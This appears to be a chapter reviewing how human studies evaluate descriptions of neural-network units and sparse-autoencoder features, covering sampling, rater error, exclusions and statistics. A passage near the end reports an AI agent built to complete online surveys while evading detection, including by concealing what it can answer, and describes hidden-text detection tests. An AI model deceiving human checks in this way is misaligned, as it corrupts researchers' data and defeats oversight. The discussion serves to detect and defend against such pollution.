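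Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. They also compared the measures on units whose correct descriptions they knew, such as a classifier's final units, which each stand for one label. On a scale where 1 means that every correct description outscores every incorrect one, correlation scored 0.88 and recall 0.67. This is good evidence for preferring correlation, though units inside a network may have no description as clear as a classifier's label.

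### Rating images from the whole range

Correlation is expensive to measure because people must judge whether the description fits images across the whole dataset. Having three crowdworkers check one description against 50,000 images would cost about $600. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2026) reduced the cost with importance sampling, in which raters see the most informative images more often and the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

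A plain random sample works badly for units that are rarely active. The unit that responds to dogs in snow, for example, is active on only 1% of images, so a random sample of 180 images contains about two that activate it, and about one such sample in six contains none. If a researcher instead draws half of the sample from the 500 active images and half from the whole dataset, about 91 of the 180 images will activate the unit. To correct for this, the researcher multiplies each image's contribution by *p*/*q*, where *p* is its chance of selection in a plain random draw and *q* is its chance under the new scheme. This weight is about 0.02 for active images and 2 for the others. The 91 active images then have a total weight of about 1.8, which is 1% of 180 and matches their share of the dataset, but the researcher has 91 judgements of them instead of two. The samples of 25 top-activating and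 25 random inputs lacked this correction.

The best scheme would select images in proportion to how much each contributes to the correlation, but nobody knows this until people have rated the images. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to guess which images each description would fit. They still drew a fifth of the sample at random so that every image could be selected. A second technique combines several people's answers while allowing for their mistakes.

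In simulations, importance sampling cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and the second technique cut the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together they made a study about 40 times cheaper. The team could check 1,000 descriptions, with 180 images and three raters for each, for $2,160. The team estimates that reaching the same accuracy with random sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000.

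The team generated the descriptions by applying five automated methods to 100 units in each of two image networks. Descriptions from the best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the units' activations. In the invented example, the description "dog" had a correlation of 0.30 even though it was wrong about 90% of dogs. The comparison is rough because real activations vary in strength and crowdworkers' mistakes lower the correlation. But descriptions that look right beside a unit's top examples can evidently be poor guides to its behavior on other inputs.

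An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reports average scores of 0.19 for Linear Explanations, 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect, and about 0.12 each for MAIA, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use large language models and can produce detailed descriptions, but they did no better than simpler methods. The researchers think this is partly because these methods focus on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific to cover weaker ones. Linear Explanations was the only one of the five designed to describe a unit's whole range of activations.

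This ranking deserves some caution. Two members of the team had developed Linear Explanations, which relied on SigLIP's guesses, and the study also used those guesses to select images and combine people's answers. When the researchers combined the answers without SigLIP, Linear Explanations still came first for both networks, but its leads over the runners-up (0.178 to 0.158 and 0.151 to 0.123) were only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The study's low scores are for ordinary neurons, and the researchers suggest that methods based on top-activating examples might do better with sparse-autoencoder features.

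The strongest activations also don't necessarily matter most to the network's output. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) report that the highest activations account for only a very small share of a neuron's causal effect. They also report that the inputs behind weaker activations often look very different from those behind the strongest ones, which is consistent with the drop in people's accuracy on less extreme query images.

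### Trying the description on new text

Another way to look for missing activations is to write new inputs that should activate a feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 text snippets that activated a feature, ten of them from the top of its ranking, and asked a language model to write ten similar texts. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activated it. The language model worked directly from the snippets, so a badly worded description of the feature could not have caused a low score.

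The main experiment used features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Of 1,347 features that an automated test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer. Most features did well, but a reader could not have told from the activating examples which 82 (6%) would do poorly.

To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with real examples for that feature, without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of a control group of 24 texts that did activate the feature. The groups are small, but a person who had understood the examples would have wrongly expected most of the failed texts to activate the feature.

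One possible cause is feature absorption. A general feature, such as one for mathematics, may stay inactive when a more specific feature, such as one for algebra, activates. The label "mathematics" would then fit all of the general feature's examples but also many texts that don't activate it. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million.

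Sensitivity measures how often inputs of the right kind activate the feature. It is a lenient test, because the new texts stay close to the examples. A feature that responded only to dogs in snow would probably score near 100%, because the language model would write more texts about dogs in snow. Someone who had named the feature "dog" would not learn from this score that it ignores other dogs. A low score is therefore evidence against a feature, but a high score doesn't justify a broad description of it.

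The researchers also had to leave out features that were rare or that stopped responding when they shortened the examples. Together, these made up 79% of the features they sampled from the million-feature autoencoder in the main experiment, and the 6% figure may not apply to them.

### Using concepts that people have already labelled

When people label images before anyone looks at a unit's activations, the top-activating examples can't influence the labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, took advantage of this with two existing collections. One contains photographs of birds with labels for attributes such as a striped belly, and the other contains everyday scenes with labels for objects. For each label, they looked for up to three features that together were active on the labelled images and inactive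 on the others. They scored the match with F1, one of the measures that passed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

"Dog" would score only 0.18 for the unit that responds to dogs in snow, despite its perfect recall.

A good match can still be a coincidence, especially with thousands of features to choose from. It can also come from something that often appears with the concept, as snow did with huskies. The researchers therefore used an image generator to change one thing in each image, such as giving a bird a spotted breast or removing an umbrella from a street scene, and checked the results by hand. If a feature represents spotted breasts, it should become active when the spots are added.

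This test gave scores near zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, as it should. With one type of autoencoder trained on the bird photographs, the features matched human labels better as their number grew to 2,048, but responses to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues conclude that a good match with human labels doesn't guarantee that features respond to the concept itself.

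The approach can only find concepts that somebody thought to label. If the collection has a label for "dog" but none for "snow", a unit that responds to dogs in snow will look like a poor dog detector rather than a good detector of dogs in snow. Somebody still has to suggest the missing concept, and top-activating examples are useful for this.

### From a description to a hypothesis

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos (2020) defend this more modest use of examples. They think that intuition is essential for building understanding, and that an intuitive method is better than an unintuitive one if all else is equal, but they complain that researchers often stop at intuition. They warn that a striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not it represents the network faithfully. They also warn that pictures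 of what activates a unit encourage people to assume that the pictures represent the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the network's task, and that the unit is typical of the network.

They want researchers to turn an intuition into a falsifiable claim. Their example of a very weak hypothesis is that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how a network functions, because nobody can say what would count against it. Predicting that such neurons exist is only slightly better, since they might exist without doing anything useful. A stronger hypothesis is a prediction about what happens when researchers intervene. For example, if the network depends on units that respond to curves, disabling them should make it worse at recognising round objects, and disabling the most selective units should impair it most.

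The top-activating examples for the dogs-in-snow unit fit at least three hypotheses: it responds to dogs, to snow, or to dogs in snow. A researcher could first write these down, then test them on images from another dataset, including dogs on grass and snow without dogs. Raters who don't know the activations could judge which descriptions fit each image. The researcher could also show raters the top images for random directions, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with sentences, to see how often people find a convincing theme where there may be none. These steps follow Leavitt and Morcos's advice to use baselines and numbers rather than impressions of selected examples.

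A description that passes these tests is a good account of what activates the unit, but the network may not rely on the unit to recognise dogs. Leavitt and Morcos mention a neuron in a language model that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. When other researchers disabled it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

Disabling a unit is also an imperfect test, because other units may do the same job. The network also learned its task with the unit in place, so the result can't show whether it needed to develop such a unit. In an earlier study, Leavitt and Morcos therefore discouraged networks from developing units that respond selectively to one class of image. The networks largely worked without such units, and some became more accurate. Because units may share work, Leavitt and Morcos also suggest disabling a combination of many units that together represent a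 feature, and comparing the damage with that from disabling single units.

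## Who takes part, who is excluded and how answers are pooled

Researchers who test an explanation on people have to decide whom to recruit, whose answers to discard and how to combine the rest. Each decision can raise or lower the published score, even if the explanation and the questions stay the same.

### Crowdworkers, students and colleagues

Most samples are small, and researchers often report little about the people in them. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 user studies. The studies had between 3 and 680 participants, and 81 had fewer than 100. Only 34 of the 121 reported how much participants knew about AI, and 57 reported how much they knew about the task's subject.

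Studies of single units can be very small. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a new way to train sparse autoencoders, used three annotators from a university to check its automated scoring. For each of 30 features, an annotator read texts that activated the feature, described in a sentence what it responded to, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. The language model GPT-5-mini agreed with 97.3% of the annotators' predictions, so the researchers considered it a suitable substitute for human annotators.

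Each annotator made 450 predictions, one for each of 15 texts on 30 features. The features came from two kinds of autoencoder with five settings each, so each combination had only three features on average. Many of the predictions were probably easy. In the researchers' example, the feature responds to round shapes, and one of the texts is a headline about Facebook. Results from three people at one university can show that the task is possible, but not how well people in general understand such features.

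Colleagues are easy to recruit and usually try hard, but they know the method and may know what result the researchers hope for. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used themselves and other lab members for the pilot of *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They found a ten-point difference in accuracy between two vision models, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. In the main experiment, with crowdworkers, they found no practically relevant difference between any of the models. The pilot may have been too small to give a reliable result, and they used it only to plan the main experiment, which is a sensible use of colleagues.

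Participants' expertise matters in some tasks but not in others. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, experts were no better than lay people at choosing the image that activated a unit. By contrast, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Zöller and colleagues in which 36 people of varied expertise used a system that builds machine-learning models automatically. Only the machine-learning experts came to understand the system's learning process better.

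The tasks may explain the different results, since anyone can compare photographs, but following a learning process requires some idea of what the steps are for. Both studies were small, though. The first study's comparison with lay people included only ten experts, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for the experts.

Participants can know the subject without knowing about machine learning. Professional fraud analysts can judge a purchase without understanding the model, and a biologist can recognise a beetle that a crowdworker can't. Oikarinen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to select images containing a "ground beetle" and told them to search for pictures if they didn't know the term. The researchers warn that crowdworkers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge. Lay participants can therefore score an accurate but technical description too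 low.

### Who remains after the quality checks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected 133,310 responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk and rejected 57,310 of them (43%). They rejected 10,570 only because the workers had taken part before. The other 46,740, or 35% of all responses, failed at least one other check.

Workers had to be in one of six English-speaking countries and have at least 2,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate of at least 99%. They also had to get all the practice trials right within two or three attempts (the paper gives both numbers) and spend at least 15 seconds on the instructions. The researchers then rejected anyone who:

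- got fewer than four of five obvious "catch" trials right
- finished in less than 135 seconds or took more than 2,500
- chose the image in the same position in over 90% of trials

The published accuracy of about 80% with photographs therefore describes only experienced, attentive crowdworkers who had passed the practice trials. If the 76,000 accepted answers were 80% correct and the 46,740 that failed a check were guesses that were right half the time, the overall accuracy would be only 69%.

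But 69% would be a worse measure of the explanations. People who click at random score 50% whichever explanation they see, so including them makes good and bad explanations look more alike. In this example, guesses make up 38% of the answers and would shrink a ten-point difference between two explanations to about six points. Researchers also need more than one check, because someone who guesses has a 19% chance of getting at least four of five catch trials right.

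Checks meant to remove people who don't try can also remove people who find the task hard. A worker who finishes in one minute has probably not looked at the images, but one who keeps failing the practice trials may have looked carefully and not understood, and a test of understanding should arguably count that person. By contrast, excluding repeat participants probably lowers the average score, since people tend to improve with practice.

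Exclusions can also bias a comparison. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel recruited people for each model and type of explanation until 63 had passed. They mention that a difficult task may frustrate workers into answering at random. If more people gave up with synthetic images than with photographs, the 63 who remained in the synthetic group would be unusually able or patient, and the gap between the two explanations would look too small. Researchers can look for this by reporting exclusions separately for each condition and the average with and without the excluded people. Anyone can calculate both averages for this experiment because Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released the rejected responses.

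### When raters make mistakes

People who pass the checks still make mistakes. To measure how often, Oikarinen and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers whether images contained clear concepts such as "lizard". Nine people judged each of 300 images, and 13% of their answers disagreed with the images' official labels. The workers probably worked quickly, since the researchers' own testing suggested that a task with 15 images took about 15 seconds. Some disagreements may also come from incomplete labels, because an image labelled as something else could still contain a lizard.

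When a concept is rare, a 13% error rate can make most "yes" answers wrong. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images show a lizard, and a rater mislabels 13% of the images with a lizard and 13% of those without. The rater correctly says "yes" to 87 lizard images but also says "yes" to 1,287 of the other 9,900, so only 6% of the "yes" answers are right.

Asking three people helps. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of them are right is

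0.87³ + 3 × 0.87² × 0.13 = 0.954

A majority vote therefore gives about 95 correct and 458 false "yes" labels. The last column of the table shows what happens to a perfect description, for a unit whose activation is 1 for the 100 lizard images and 0 for all others. The correlation between "lizard" and this unit should be 1.

| Rule for labelling an image "yes" | Correct "yes" labels | False "yes" labels | Measured correlation |
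|---|---|---|---|
| One rater says yes | 87 | 1,287 | 0.21 |
| At least two of three say yes | 95 | 458 | 0.39 |
| All three say yes | 66 | 22 | 0.70 |

Requiring all three to agree gives the best correlation here but misses a third of the lizards. Bayesian pooling avoids having to choose a cut-off. It replaces the yes-or-no label with the probability that the concept is present, given the answers and how common the concept is. For *m* raters, of whom *y* say yes, with error rate *e* and a prior probability *p* that the concept is present:

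probability = *p*(1 − *e*)^*y* *e*^(*m* − *y*) / [*p*(1 − *e*)^*y* *e*^(*m* − *y*) + (1 − *p*)*e*^*y* (1 − *e*)^(*m* − *y*)]

The first term in the denominator covers the case where the concept is present, and the second covers the case where it is absent. With *p* = 0.01 and *e* = 0.13, the probability that the concept is present is 75% after three "yes" answers, but only 6% after two "yes" answers and one "no". A majority vote would treat both sets of answers as a definite "yes".

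The prior probability that a concept is present can outweigh the raters' answers. In their main results, Oikarinen and colleagues use the image-text model SigLIP to set this prior for each image, within limits of 0.001 and 0.999. At the upper limit, the formula still gives a 77% probability that the concept is present after all three raters have said "no". In the earlier version of their study, using SigLIP's priors instead of a fixed 1% raised the average correlation for all five description methods on both networks. The labels may have become more accurate, but the scores are no longer purely human judgements.

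The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently and are equally likely to err in either direction. Three people who all mistake another insect for a ground beetle will agree and be wrong, and pooling their answers will make the wrong answer look more certain. The interface may also make one kind of mistake more likely. These raters clicked on the images they thought contained the concept, so someone who did nothing answered "no" for every image.

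Random mistakes lower the correlation of a good description and pull accuracy in a two-image test towards 50%. A habit of saying "yes" can instead raise a score, especially in studies that show only a unit's top-activating images. Suppose a description fits half of those images. If raters say "yes" to a fifth of the images without looking and judge the rest correctly, approval rises from 50% to 60%. With images from the whole dataset, most of the careless "yes" answers would be wrong, and the correlation would fall. Researchers could measure the habit by including descriptions they know to be wrong.

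### Averages that combine two groups

Even when nobody makes careless mistakes, an average accuracy of 80% can come from different patterns of individual accuracy. Every participant might be right 80% of the time, or 60% of them might get everything right while the other 40% guess. Results for Baer and colleagues' correct heatmaps were closer to the second case, with some participants doing very well and others staying near chance.

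If the people who guess are the ones who will use the explanation, it matters whether everyone is moderately accurate or some people don't understand the explanation at all. This also affects what a researcher should do next, since the explanation may need more detail in the first case and better instructions in the second.

A graph of individual scores would usually distinguish the two cases. If everyone had a true accuracy of 80% and completed 40 trials, most would score between 67% and 93%. In the mixed group, the scores would form one cluster near 50% and another at 100%. With only five trials each, the clusters would overlap, because someone who guesses has a 19% chance of getting at least four right.

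An average can also hide differences between units. A model with an average score of 80% could have units that are all fairly clear, or some that are obvious and some that nobody can interpret. The error bars in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* show the uncertainty in the average rather than the spread across units, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel point out that units within a single model differ considerably.

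### Why people and units are both samples

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about people and units beyond those they tested. A study with 1,000 participants and ten units can measure very accurately how well people understand those ten units, but another ten might have given a different result. Asking three participants hundreds of questions each doesn't make them representative either. The three professional fraud analysts, for example, reviewed hundreds of purchases in each condition, but their results might not hold for other analysts.

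A simple formula shows how the two kinds of sampling combine. Let *P* be the number of people, *U* the number of units and *N* the total number of answers. If people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of *σ*ₚ, those of units have a standard deviation of *σ*ᵤ, and *σ*ₑ is the remaining variation between answers, then roughly:

standard error = √(*σ*ₚ²/*P* + *σ*ᵤ²/*U* + *σ*ₑ²/*N*)

Collecting more answers from the same people about the same units reduces only the last term. The table assumes an average accuracy of 80%, with standard deviations of 10 points between people and 15 between units. The margins of error are about two standard errors in each direction.

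| People | Units | Answers | Margin if all answers were independent | Margin from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 84 | 2,520 | ±1.6 points | ±4.3 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | ±0.8 points | ±9.3 points |
| 3 | 30 | 1,350 | ±2.1 points | ±12.7 points |

The second design has the most answers and the smallest apparent margin, but its real margin is more than twice the first design's. For the third design, even the larger margin is too small, because three people are too few to estimate how much people differ.

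The first row uses the numbers from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's design for each model and type of explanation. They calculated from their pilot that they needed about 86 units to detect a ten-point difference, and wanted 30 answers per unit. They thought that much longer sessions would make workers lose focus, so each person did 40 real trials. They settled on 84 units, which requires 84 × 30/40 = 63 people.

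The error bars come from repeatedly resampling the units, so they account for the choice of units but not fully for the choice of people. Different people judged each model, so a small difference between two models could partly reflect differences between two groups of workers. A mixed-effects model, a standard statistical method that estimates variation between people and between units together, would account for both.

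These methods assume that researchers drew the people and units at random from the groups they want to describe. No formula can correct the bias that comes from testing only hand-picked units or only students. Bigger samples narrow the margin of error but leave that bias unchanged.

### Participants who answer with AI

Online participants may now get their answers from a language model. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33% and 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they hired to summarise abstracts had used one. According to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), Veselovsky and colleagues later found that up to 24% of crowdworkers used a language model even when asked not to.

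In a pilot by Rilla and colleagues on the platform Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. People can copy text for innocent reasons, but one response appeared to come from a language model, since it included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

A program can also take an entire survey without a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS), Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that evaded detection 99.8% of the time. It passed logic puzzles, checks on whether it followed instructions, and "reverse shibboleths", which are questions that an AI can answer but most people can't, so the agent has to avoid revealing that it can answer them.

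Critics reply that this shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many are taking part in studies. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between people who get help from AI, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that run their own accounts on a survey platform. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second kind, and that platforms can detect false accounts from their behaviour over time. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is reasonable.

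Two attempts to count AI responses reached different totals, but both found the highest rate on Mechanical Turk. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people they had met in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely failed, including one that looks for unnatural typing and one with instructions in transparent text that only an AI would read. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. Across the survey platforms, the failure rate was 6% on Prolific, between 8.6% and 19.6% on five others, and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

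The other count, which Prolific funded, found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's objection that outside researchers can't check the result because Prolific hasn't released its detection tool. The two teams also measured different things. The first study's 41% may include people who failed a typing test because they pasted text or looked up answers, so it isn't necessarily the share of AI agents.

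Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel recruited participants for their experiment through Mechanical Turk, as did Oikarinen and colleagues for their measurement of rater error. The platform closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), so nobody can repeat either study with the same pool of workers. Researchers who move to another platform should measure the error rate again rather than assume it is still 13%.

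### What AI answers do to a prediction test

Bad online data can come from basic scripts and from people, as well as from capable AI. The responses that Prolific's tool flagged were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, so the team thinks they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that some apparent bots were people with little English answering surveys from abroad for money. Scripts and people who can't read the instructions would push scores on a prediction test towards chance.

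Using a good chatbot to answer would often raise a participant's score. Three chatbots that took the Prolific team's survey did better than people on nearly all measures. A high score would then show that the chatbot understood the explanation, even if no participant did.

AI answers can also exaggerate how much an explanation helps. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised people's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 by 2 points and the stronger AI predictor's accuracy by about 15. If a fifth of the supposed participants in such a study copied their answers from that AI, the measured gain would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 4.6 points, more than twice the gain for people. The exaggeration would be smaller in tasks where explanations don't help AI predictors either, as Karvonen and colleagues found with descriptions of a model's internal activity.

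Quality checks may increase the proportion of AI agents in a sample. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed attention checks to catch human error, while language models can follow complicated instructions. Suppose 10 of 100 participants are AI agents. If the checks exclude a third of the 90 people and none of the agents, the agents' share rises from 10% to 14%.

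Annotators who use AI can undermine a study that relies on people to validate an AI judge. In the *C2R* study, GPT-5-mini's predictions matched those of three annotators almost perfectly. There is no sign that those annotators used AI, but if crowdworkers in a similar study did, researchers would be comparing one language model with another. They would mistake a high match rate for agreement with people, and the answers alone would not reveal the error.

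Asking participants not to use AI and blocking copy and paste both help, but some people will still use AI on another device or retype its answers. Detection tests like those of Zhang, Walatka and colleagues can miss people who use AI only to help with their answers. Researchers could therefore have a small group do the same task under supervision, with the same instructions and questions. If the online group scored much higher, or benefited much more from the explanation, AI use would be one possible reason. For a fair comparison, the two groups would need to be similar in age, education and experience.
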